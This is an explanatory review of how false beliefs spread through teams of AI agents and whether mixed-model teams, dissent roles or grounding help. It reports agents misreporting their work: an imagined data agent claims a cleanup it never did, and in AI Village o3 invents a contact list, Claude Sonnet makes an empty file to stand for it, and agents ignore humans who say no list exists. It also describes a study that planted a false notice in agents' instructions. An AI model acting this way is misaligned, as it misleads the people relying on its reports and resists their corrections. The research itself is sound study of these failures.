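# Mixed-model teams and assigned dissent as remedies for shared false beliefs among AI agents

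## How does one agent's mistake become a whole team's belief?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by repeatedly planning a step, acting through a tool such as a code interpreter or a web browser, and reading the result. A team of agents, usually called a multi-agent system in the literature, consists of two or more agents whose behaviour depends on one another. For example, one agent may collect data while a second analyses it and a third checks the report. Teams can take on work that would overflow a single model's memory, and in principle the members can catch each other's errors, but they can also pass errors on. A *shared false belief* is a wrong claim that several agents in a team accept and act on. An *error cascade* is the spread of one mistake from agent to agent as each reuses the others' output. Here, an agent believes a claim when its output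 states or depends on it.

Researchers have proposed four remedies. A developer can build a *mixed team*, whose agents run on models from different *model families* (models from one developer or built on one base model). The developer can also give one agent an *assigned dissent role*, an instruction to object regardless of what it would otherwise conclude. The older name for this role is devil's advocate. In *independent re-derivation*, an agent works out a result again without seeing the first answer or the work behind it. *Grounding* is the rule that a claim counts only if a tool output, file or source supports it. Most experiments on these remedies measure the accuracy of the team's final answer, and few track a false claim through a team as it works. Final-answer accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a false belief spread, because a team can answer wrongly without any cascade or hold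 a false belief that doesn't affect the answer.

### What an agent sees of its teammates' work

The language model inside an agent has no direct view of the team. What it does next depends on its training and the text it receives, called its *context*. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams to networks of computers because each member works from its own local context, sees only part of the overall state, and learns about the rest through messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, counts structured requests, prose messages and shared file systems equally as links, because each lets one agent's output change what another does. In the report's consultations with industry, deliberately connected agents were still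 rare in mid-2026. Coding was the main exception, since commercial coding agents already start worker agents in parallel.

In an imaginary research team of five, a lead agent hands out work to a data agent, an analysis agent, a writing agent and a review agent. The data agent writes a script to remove duplicates from a dataset in which every record appears twice. The script compares whole rows, including a row number that differs in every row, so it finds no matches and deletes nothing. The data agent nevertheless reports that it has removed the duplicates. The analysis agent then works with double the true sample, so its standard errors are too small by a factor of √2, about 1.4, and some chance differences look significant. The writing agent gives the doubled sample size and describes the data as cleaned. The review agent compares the text with the tables, finds that they agree, and approves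 the text.

After the first step, each agent in this story does its job correctly but starts from a false premise. One reason the premise survives is that the analysis agent may receive the summary and the file but not the script. Even with the script, little prompts the agent to check it, because a teammate's sentence sits in its context alongside the user's instructions and tool output, and often nothing marks which of these anyone has verified. Training also contributes. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends the prompt, and when the sender is another agent, this habit leads the model to trust that agent's output. They also describe a "task verification gap", in which checks cover each agent's piece but never the whole.

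*AgentAsk* (2025) compares the result to a spreadsheet with a subtle formula error that makes every later chart wrong. The comparison leaves out repetition. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), cascades arise when agents treat peer output as a premise, when repetition adds social reinforcement, and when agents store and reuse unverified claims. In the research team, the review agent reads in the data agent's report, the notes to the analysis, and the draft that the data are clean, but all three statements trace back to one script that did nothing.

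How far the error travels depends on which agents read each other's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the common arrangements. In a pipeline, where each agent hands its work to the next, an early error can contaminate all later work. A lead agent with several workers can contain an error by checking their results against independent evidence, or spread it to the whole team by giving every worker the same false premise. In a hierarchy, correct findings from lower-level agents can be lost when the agent above summarises them badly. On a shared board that every agent reads, an unsupported claim spreads as agents keep reading it, unless its source and status stay attached.

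A mistake can spread with very little communication, as it did in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list, and each lost more than eight hours of working time. The team was already mixed, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

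### The cascade model

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a single wrong claim spreads, using the kind of mathematics epidemiologists use for infections. An agent has adopted the claim in a given round if its output entails the claim, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. The writing agent's phrase "after removal of duplicates" meets the first test. The analysis agent meets the second even if it never mentions duplicates, because its sample size is correct only if there are none.

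Each agent *i* has an adoption probability sᵢ(t), its chance of holding the claim in round t. Coverage, S(t), is the average of these probabilities over all agents. A team is in *false consensus* when most of its agents hold the same wrong claim and keep holding it. Formally, S(t) must rise above a threshold chosen in advance and stay there for a set number of rounds, which excludes brief spikes that the team corrects.

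Three further quantities drive the model. The communication graph A is a table with aᵢⱼ = 1 where agent *i* reads the output of agent *j*, and 0 elsewhere. The adoption rate β is the chance, per round, that one teammate who holds the claim leads a given reader to adopt it. The recovery rate δ is the chance, per round, that a holder drops it again, and it lumps together forgetting, self-correction and outside verification. From one round to the next,

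sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · fᵢ(t)

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t))

The first term is the belief that survives from the previous round, and the second is new adoption by an agent that did not yet hold the claim. The product is the chance that every teammate the agent reads fails to pass the claim on, so fᵢ is the chance that at least one succeeds. With β = 0.37, one certain holder converts a reader with probability 0.37, and three holders do so with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 0.75. The formula treats the three as independent attempts, which is reasonable for repeated exposure but not for evidence, since the three documents the review agent reads in the example all depend on the same faulty script.

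When hardly anyone holds the claim yet, the product is close to a simple sum, and the whole team obeys

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) · s(t)

where I is the identity matrix. Repeated multiplication by a matrix grows or shrinks according to its largest eigenvalue. Here that is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A), the spectral radius of A, measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. The error therefore grows from a small start when

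βρ(A) > δ

In a team of *n* agents who all read one another, the spectral radius is n − 1. In a star, where n − 1 workers exchange messages only with a hub, it is √(n − 1).

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to teams of five agents run for five rounds, with 20 trials per arrangement. For the fully connected team, they found β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Extrapolating these values to six fully connected agents, for which the spectral radius is 5, gives βρ(A) = 1.85, about 74 times δ. If one agent starts out certain of the claim and the other five do not hold it, the full equations give coverage of 0.47 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.95 after three, before it settles at about 0.97. To fall below the threshold at this recovery rate, β would have to be under 0.005. Raising δ alone cannot achieve this, because δ is a probability and cannot reach 1.85. Even if half the holders dropped the claim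 in every round, coverage would still level off just under 0.6.

These values, however, come from trials in which teams passed round a random, meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as converted once its output contained the codeword. The β of 0.37 is therefore a rate of copying, not of belief, and the δ of 0.025 doesn't measure how often agents correct an error, since a codeword is neither true nor false. The model tracked the codeword closely, with mean squared errors mostly around 10⁻³, or typical misses of a few percentage points. It was less accurate on logs of runs with actual false claims, where the mean squared error was 0.029, a typical miss of about 17 points. A separate fit to a four-agent team in AutoGen, a framework in which agents share a group chat, gave β = 0.26 and δ = 0.10. Recovery is four times as fast in that team, but the team is still far above the threshold, at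 0.78 against 0.10.

The threshold fails on a one-way chain. In the chain Xie and colleagues built, agent 0 writes to agent 1, agent 1 to agent 2, and so on, with no messages back. All eigenvalues of such a graph are zero, so βρ(A) is zero for any β and the criterion predicts no growth. Yet coverage in the chain reached 0.92. The criterion detects feedback, in which a claim returns to its holders through loops and builds up. A chain has no loops, but a claim can spread along it by getting through each handoff once. If each handoff succeeds with probability 0.9, three in a row succeed with probability 0.73. The research team's path from data to analysis to write-up to review is such a chain, so a reading below the threshold would not rule out the spread of a false claim. Xie and colleagues call the indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

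### A planted error in six frameworks

The same study also traced a meaningful false claim through working teams. Xie and colleagues added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's standing instructions, then recorded which agents incorporated or relied on it. They did not count agents that explicitly rejected the notice. The teams had three or four members and ran on six widely used frameworks. LangChain and MetaGPT teams were arranged as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI teams as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL teams as groups in which every agent reads everything.

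In five of the six teams, every agent ended up with the false claim in every run. The exception was LangChain, where the share of agents holding it averaged 89.2% and varied widely between runs. How the agents were connected mainly affected how fast the claim spread. The share climbed step by step along the chains, jumped in the stars once the hub had adopted the claim, and was near total within three steps in the groups. Every team included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but that did not protect it. In the LangChain team, the reviewer came last and had no channel back to the earlier roles, so even a sound objection could not have changed what they believed.

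Errors spread much further when they started at the hub. In the two star-shaped teams, an error that began there reached 100% adoption. One that began with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because it could spread only if the hub adopted it. This gap is wider than the shape of the network explains. In a star with three workers, the linear model gives an error at the hub only √3 (about 1.7) times the early weight of the same error at a worker, but the observed ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. Workers probably follow a coordinator more readily than a coordinator follows workers, which the model cannot represent with a single β for all links. For the research team, it would be worse if the lead agent said the data were clean than if the data agent did.

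Xie and colleagues also varied when they corrected the mistake. On average, teams had produced 1.0 contaminated rounds of work when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4, and 3.9 at step 6. The researchers call this consensus inertia. The measure counts the work done on the false premise before the correction, so it was bound to rise with delay. It measures how much work a team would have to redo, not whether agents resist a late correction. AI Village is better evidence of resistance, though it is a single anecdote.

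The most serious limit on the 100% figures is that the notice was in the agents' standing instructions, which agents are meant to follow and which carry the deployer's authority. A teammate's message lacks that authority. When Xie and colleagues sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message instead, the share of final outputs that carried it was usually between zero and about 12%, based on 60 runs for each combination of framework and task type. The exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, at 46.7%. More persuasive versions of the claims corrupted most final outputs in every framework except CrewAI. A team's β therefore depends heavily on how a claim arrives. The data agent's report falls somewhere between a standing instruction and an ordinary message, since it is only a message but comes from the one teammate responsible for the data.

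### Errors that nobody planted

Records of ordinary failures give some idea of what actually happens to errors in these systems, beyond what planted errors show to be possible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which the agents had made all the errors themselves. The original fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

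This fits a low δ, with two reservations. The sample contains only failures, so by design it excludes runs in which a teammate caught the error in time, and it can't be used to calculate a recovery rate. Also, a language model, Anthropic's Claude, annotated the runs, with one instance per run. The study does establish that ignorance was seldom the only problem in these failures, because the contradicting observation was usually somewhere in the record, as the unchanged row count would be in the duplicates case.

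Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tracked errors through a pipeline of three agents answering 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question with that proposal in view, and a critic gave the final answer. Barrak scored the answer after each stage, counting a *repair* when an agent turned a wrong answer into a right one and a *harm* when it did the reverse. Most of the failures that the pipeline could not recover from began with the planner. Because all three agents saw the question, the scoring cannot fully distinguish later agents trusting a wrong proposal from later agents making the same mistake independently. These two explanations call for different remedies.

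### Where each remedy acts

Mixed teams are meant to counter the blind spot by reducing the number of agents that would hold the false claim before anyone has spoken. If all five members of the research team run on one model, and that model tends to compare whole rows when it looks for duplicates, a second agent asked to clean the data may write the same useless script. An agent running on a model from another family may avoid that mistake.

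Grounding lowers β. For example, other agents would not use the claim that the duplicates are gone until it came with row counts from before and after the script ran. Xie and colleagues built a defence that traces each claim back to its origin, and it works largely by lowering β. Lowering β can help even if the team stays above the threshold. In the six-agent calculation, nearly all the agents hold the claim after three rounds when β is 0.37, but at most 2.8 on average hold it after five rounds when β is 0.05.

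Re-deriving a claim independently raises δ. If an agent recounts the duplicates from the raw file without having read the data agent's report, it gives the other agents a reason to drop the claim, as long as it sends them its result.

An agent assigned to dissent can lower β by objecting before the other agents have built on the claim. A later objection has to raise δ instead. Either way, the effect depends on whether the other agents respond to the reasons given or fall into *conformity*, which means adopting whatever answer their peers state, with or without a good reason.

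## How much independent evidence does another model add?

A mixed team protects against a shared false belief only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose that each of five agents gets 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 5.8% of the questions. If all five get the same 20% wrong, the vote is wrong on 20% too, and adding more agents of the same kind doesn't help. If half of each agent's errors are shared by the whole team and half are independent, the vote is wrong on 11% of the questions, and adding more agents can bring that down towards 10% but no lower. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term *shared-error floor* for the share of cases in which every model gives the same wrong answer.

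In the research team, the useless duplicate-removal script would be a slip if one run in five produced it, and a common error if the model usually writes it. The agents' answers alone don't show which it is, because five agents that share an error agree as firmly as five that are right.

Almost all the evidence here comes from benchmark questions that models answered alone or after reading each other's answers. It covers whether the answers were correct, but not how a false claim spreads through a team at work.

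### Effective team size

Survey statisticians have long had a related problem. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten people from different households, because members of a household resemble each other. Leslie Kish's correction from 1965 converts such a sample into the number of independent people who would supply as much information. For agents, the *effective team size* is

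N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors. If both agents have the error rate e,

ρ = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e))

The correlation ρ is 0 when two agents fail together only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when each fails only when the other does. In the half-and-half example, two agents fail together on 11.1% of the questions, compared with 4% by chance. So ρ is 0.44, and the five agents provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones.

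The formula follows from the variance of an average. Each agent scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If N agents are independent and each is right with probability p, their average score has variance p(1 − p)/N. A correlation of ρ between agents multiplies this variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The effective team size is the number of independent agents whose average score would have the same variance.

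Five agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent agents, and at ρ = 0.2 they count as about 2.8. As the team grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.6 thirty agents count as about 1.6 and no team can exceed 1.67. Lowering the correlation of a five-agent team from 0.6 to 0.2 raises N_eff more than adding any number of agents with the same correlation of 0.6.

The measure describes how much evidence the team supplies, not whether that evidence supports the right answer. If the members are wrong more often than right on a yes-or-no question, more independent votes make the majority more likely to be wrong. Shared difficulty also raises ρ, because agents that get easy questions right and hard ones wrong have correlated errors even if they have nothing else in common.

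### Teams of up to thirty agents

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied this measure to teams of up to thirty agents. (Ringelmann's rope-pulling data, from 1913, show people in larger groups each contributing less.) The main experiments used three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Ministral-8B from Mistral. Narrower checks used Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning switched on, and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The teams worked on three sets of questions:

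- MMLU-Hard, 724 difficult four-option exam questions
- GSM-Hard, 1,017 arithmetic word problems with a free numerical answer
- GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions with four options.

Each agent first answered alone. In two further rounds, it read the other members' answers and the short reasons for them, and could revise its own answer. The team's answer was the most common final answer.

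Two control conditions kept the revision prompt, an instruction to consider what other team members had said, but changed the text that followed. In the self-correction condition, that text was the agent's own earlier answer, formatted like a teammate's message. In the noise condition, it consisted of answers to unrelated questions. If debate helps because agents learn from their peers, it should beat both controls.

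For Qwen2.5-7B, Bertalanič and Fortuna report the following percentages of questions, with thirty agents in every team:

| Question set | One agent correct | Team correct, debate | Team correct, self-correction | All agree on a wrong answer, debate | All agree on a wrong answer, self-correction | All agree on a wrong answer, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5 | 57.9 | 58.7 | 30 | 24 | 14 |
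| GSM-Hard | 10.0 | 26.4 | 28.2 | 26 | 3 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3 | 31.8 | 31.3 | 48 | 35 | 11 |

Most of the apparent benefit of debate comes from answering twice rather than from exchanging arguments. On GSM-Hard, debate raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, but agents that saw only their own earlier answers gained 18. A statistical equivalence test put the difference between the two conditions within five points on all three question sets. Voting alone explains none of the gain, since a vote over the first-round answers to GSM-Hard was no more accurate with thirty agents than with two.

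The prompt may partly explain the size of that benefit. It asked for the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, in at most four lines, so agents gave their first answer to a word problem before writing out any working. They could build on written working only from the revision round onwards. A model that reasons before it answers would probably gain less from revising.

Unanimous wrong answers are more direct evidence of false consensus, although they were measured at one moment and don't show whether the belief lasts. After debate, all thirty agents gave the same wrong answer to 48% of the GPQA questions. The rate was 35% under self-correction, where agents reread only their own answers, and 11% when they read irrelevant text. On GSM-Hard, it was 26% after debate and 3% after self-correction. Reading each other's answers removed dissent that could have prompted a check, but team accuracy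 was nearly the same under debate and self-correction, so comparing only the teams' final answers would not have revealed the difference.

Agents in these debates learned from each other, but they also adopted each other's errors, so agreement could increase without the team becoming more accurate. In teams of ten working on MMLU-Hard, wrong agents facing a correct majority adopted its answer in 89% of 141 cases, but correct agents facing a wrong majority gave way in 60% of 119 cases. On GSM-Hard the rates were 79% and 24%, perhaps because a worked calculation makes it easier for an agent to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

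How far they converge depends on how much they read. Bertalanič and Fortuna derive, from a model in which each exposure to the leading answer has a fixed chance of converting an agent, that agreement after τ rounds with k peers each is about

1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^(kτ)

where ρ₀ is the agreement before any exchange and α the chance of conversion per exposure. Only the product kτ matters in this expression. In the experiments, agents that read two peers for six rounds did end up about as much in agreement as agents that read four peers for three. The match was looser after a single round. Limiting each agent to a few teammates therefore delays convergence, and extra rounds undo the delay.

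### Counting answers and counting evidence

The effective team sizes in this study depend heavily on how one measures ρ. Kish's formula is exact when ρ is the correlation between agents in whether their answers are right or wrong. By this measure, thirty runs of one small Qwen model, at a fairly low randomness setting, had a ρ of 0.91 to 0.92 after debate on all three question sets, so they counted as about 1.1 agents. On the multiple-choice questions, the correlation was already 0.96 for MMLU-Hard and 0.92 for GPQA before the agents had read anything from each other, so debate was not the main cause.

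The headline figures instead measure how varied the answers are. The effective team size is 2^H, where H is the Shannon entropy of the team's answers in bits. For thirty agents, it is 1 if all agree, 1.28 if 28 answer B and two answer C, and 2 if they split evenly between B and C.

This scale counts different answers, not independent evidence. On a four-option question it can never exceed 4, so it can understate independence. Thirty fully independent agents that were each right 70% of the time, with their errors spread evenly, would score only about 2.5 because they would mostly agree on the right answer. On free-answer questions the scale can overstate independence. Thirty Qwen agents in the self-correction condition scored 6.1 on GSM-Hard because their wrong answers varied widely, but their correctness correlation of 0.69 makes them equivalent to only 1.4 independent agents. Bertalanič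 and Fortuna acknowledge that treating entropy as a count of voters is a heuristic, and they report both scales.

They modeled how redundancy changes with team size by fitting the curve ρ = c·N^(−β), where ρ is the correlation and N is the number of agents. If β is zero, the correlation stays the same as agents join, and the effective size levels off at 1/c. Every debating team they tested followed this pattern. A curve fitted to teams of two, three and five agents predicted the effective size of larger single-model teams with average errors of 5.5% to 11.9%, depending on the model, so c is useful for planning if the curve fits.

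### What mixing three families added

The mixed teams had equal numbers of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B agents, up to ten of each, and debated roughly 200 questions from each question set. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that c fell from 0.85 in the Qwen-only team to 0.54 in the mixed team on MMLU-Hard, from 0.57 to 0.35 on GSM-Hard, and from 0.81 to 0.56 on GPQA. If these figures are taken at face value, the ceiling on MMLU-Hard rose from 1.18 effective agents to 1.86. They conclude that, of the changes they tested, only mixing raised the ceiling.

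The measured gain was much smaller. With thirty agents on MMLU-Hard, the entropy scale gives 1.12 effective agents for the Qwen-only team and 1.34 for the mixed one. The fitted curve predicts 1.80 for the mixed team, which is far too high, probably because the fit targets the ratio N_eff/N, which is tiny in large teams. An error of 0.46 effective agents changes the ratio by only 0.015 when N is 30, so the small teams largely determine c. When Bertalanič and Fortuna used small mixed teams to predict larger ones, the average error was 27%.

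Pairwise agreement, the chance that two agents give the same answer, provides another check. In the final round on MMLU-Hard, agreement in the thirty-agent mixed team was 0.879 between agents of the same family and 0.834 between agents of different families, with a weighted average of 0.849. By Kish's formula, a uniform agreement of 0.879 is equivalent to 1.13 effective agents, and the mixed team's average is equivalent to 1.17. The actual Qwen-only team agreed more, at 0.94, which gives 1.06. By either measure, replacing twenty of thirty Qwen agents with agents from two other developers added between 0.1 and 0.2 of an independent agent. Raw agreement is a rough stand-in for correlated error because it includes agreement on right answers.

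Qwen is also a convenient baseline, because it was the least varied of the three models. On the entropy scale, the debating teams of thirty compare as follows:

| Question set | Qwen only | Llama only | Ministral only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

A Ministral-only team was more varied than the mixed team on all three sets. The mixed team answered fewer questions than the others, so small differences mean little, but the pattern does not support the idea that mixing itself produced much variety. Mixing also did not reliably improve accuracy. With thirty agents, the mixed team scored 32.0% on GSM-Hard against 26.4% for the Qwen-only team, but 44.5% against 57.9% on MMLU-Hard and 30.3% against 31.8% on GPQA. Weaker members or a harder selection of questions could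 explain the large drop on MMLU-Hard.

Two points favour mixed teams. First, the agreement figures come from the final round, after the agents had read each other's answers, so conformity had already reduced some of the difference between model families. Second, a small change in effective size can come with a larger change in disagreement. Two agents differed on about 6% of the MMLU-Hard questions in the Qwen-only team and about 16% in the mixed team. If a team treats disagreement as a signal to check something, the mixed team had well over twice as many signals.

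Stronger models looked still more redundant. On the entropy scale, thirty debating agents counted as 1.03 to 1.24 agents for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.04 to 1.10 for Gemini Flash-Lite. Five agents running Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning counted as 1.02, and a single such agent answered 87% of MMLU-Hard correctly. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this redundancy to stronger conformity. However, agents that are right 87% of the time will mostly give the same answer, so these figures don't show that stronger models share more of their errors. Showing that would require a measure that is limited to errors or corrected for accuracy.

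### How alike are the errors of different developers' models?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. They used published answers from 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models on 12,032 questions from the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

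On Helm, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42.3%, against 12.7% by chance. The two results are close after correcting for chance, at about 0.40 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their deviations from human ratings had a correlation of roughly 0.65, though the human ratings are also judgements.

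In a regression on Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies shared a wrong answer about 60% of the time. The estimate rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate, while coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, a common developer added about 7 points, a common base architecture about 8, and higher accuracy in both models about 5. Shared origins may matter more there because many models on that leaderboard are variants of a few open base models. The Helm result suggests that, in a mixed team built from the strongest models available, changing supplier removes little of the overlap.

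Company names can also be a poor guide to whether two models are related. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A team of these two models would look mixed but have almost no variety in its mistakes.

This measure leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and they fail independently, both fail on 4%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they agree on a falsehood on 2.4% of all questions. If they fail on exactly the same questions, the same 60% rate produces a figure of 12%. The danger for a team depends on both how often its models fail together and how often they then make the same error.

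Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two in one number, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It starts from the agreement that independent models would show given their accuracies. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options, that is

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

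The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. CAPA is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. Because κ adjusts for accuracy, a less accurate pair of models can agree less often than a more accurate pair and still have a higher κ. Two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions and give the same answer 90% of the time have a κ of 0.46, because independent models with that accuracy would agree on 81.3% of answers. Two models that are each 60% accurate on such questions and agree 75% of the time have a κ of 0.57, because independent models with that accuracy would agree on only 41.3%.

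CAPA also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. In place of accuracy, CAPA uses the average probability on the correct option. If one model puts 51% on A and 49% on B, and another puts 49% on A and 51% on B, a comparison of top choices would record complete disagreement. CAPA's observed agreement on that question is about 0.5, almost the same as if both models put 51% on A and 49% on B.

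With this measure, Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, computed each model's average similarity to models from other developers. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy on both question sets, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, and alternative measures showed the same trend. Because the measure corrects for accuracy, this means the more capable models were more alike in their mistakes, not just right together more often. The finding agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but the two studies' data overlap because both drew on the same leaderboard. Both studies also used models from 2025 or earlier.

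### 125 votes from five models

If errors are this similar, collecting more votes should help little when there is no outside check. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters. For each yes-or-no question, it pooled 25 answers from each model, 125 in all. The questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training data ended. None of five voting rules, including weighting by the models' stated confidence, consistently beat a single answer.

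Asking one model the same question many times mostly gave the same answer. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. In this sense, another run of the same model adds less evidence than the number of votes suggests.

The test has weaknesses as evidence about correlated error. Three of the question sets had 100 questions each and the fourth had 35. Scores on the sets of 100 were often uncertain by eight points or more either way, so the test could have missed moderate gains. The small set came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which selects for errors that models share. The forecasting questions cannot show whether errors are correlated either, because if no model has any information about an outcome, votes will stay at chance level even when the errors are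 independent.

The same researchers' work on mathematics provides more direct evidence. When more than one model got a problem from the MATH collection wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, although they could have written any number. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that when a model's most frequent answer was wrong, it accounted for 65% to 87% of the model's wrong responses on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME, a harder competition. Voting works better when wrong answers scatter, and *LLMs as a Jury* found that agreement across models helped to select correct answers on AIME. How much another model adds evidently depends on the task as well as the models.

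### Why do separately built models fail alike?

Common training data is the most obvious possible cause. Developers use much of the same public text, so a widespread misconception can enter every model. None of these studies could vary the training data directly, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether shared knowledge is the whole explanation. They gave models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and made them choose A, B, C or D for each. There was no right answer to know, yet some pairs of models still agreed more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's κ of up to 0.35.

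Cohen's κ subtracts the agreement that would result if both models favoured the same letter, so the models must have reacted alike to something in the strings themselves. Shared facts can't explain that, so part of the similarity comes from habits of response. Random strings provide no evidence of how much these habits contribute to shared errors about facts.

Training on other models' outputs could also plausibly lead to shared errors. If a developer uses a competitor's model to write or grade training examples, the new model can pick up the older one's mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep out models that a developer had trained from another of its own, but this doesn't rule out training on a competitor's outputs. Such training could explain the near-identical errors of text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, but so could a common base model.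 None of the four studies compared otherwise similar models with and without this kind of training, so its share of the effect remains unmeasured.

Shared training conventions may also make models more similar. Most developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on instructions and preferred responses, and they have similar ideas of what a good response looks like. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises with capability more strongly among instruction-tuned models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They also examined Mamba, which processes text differently from the usual transformer, and found that this difference may not be enough to make a model's errors more distinctive. Their analysis of causes was preliminary, but it gives little reason to expect that a different architecture alone would supply an independent check.

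The questions themselves can make models look alike. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. But the chance baselines in both leaderboard studies assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. Test writers deliberately include plausible wrong options, and two models with entirely separate histories could both choose the same one. Two agents on a team would then still share a false answer, whatever the cause.

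If a faulty answer key marks a correct option as wrong, accurate models will choose that option together and be counted as sharing an error. Such questions make up a growing share of a model's recorded errors as it improves, so they would also make measured similarity rise with accuracy. The measures used by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues cannot by themselves distinguish this from a real shared mistake, so the trend among the most accurate models may look steeper than it is.

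## Do teams of mixed models reach fewer false conclusions?

Models from different developers share many errors but not all of them, so a mixed team starts with some useful disagreement. The benefit depends on how the team turns several answers into one. Teams whose members answer as equals have three main ways of doing this. In a vote without contact, each member answers alone and the most common answer wins. In a discussion, members read each other's answers and revise their own. With a judge, members answer alone and another model, or a panel of models, picks one answer.

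The answer depends just as much on what a mixed team is compared with. In the experiments below, mixed teams easily beat their average member and often beat repeated answers from one model, but their votes tended to score lower than their best member. All of these experiments score only final answers, and none tracks what happens to a false claim as a team works.

### A vote among four developers' models

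Ning Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* reports the most favourable results for mixing models. The panel consisted of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Qwen first answered each problem 12 times. Every method then chose from these same 12 answers, so none could win by having better candidates.

The baseline, known as self-consistency, picks Qwen's own most frequent answer. For the cross-model consensus, the other three models each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or each other's work. Each candidate scored one point for every model whose answer matched it, and its frequency in Qwen's pool served only to break ties. Liu reports these percentages of correct answers:

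| Question set | Questions | Qwen's most frequent answer | Cross-model consensus | Pool contains a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
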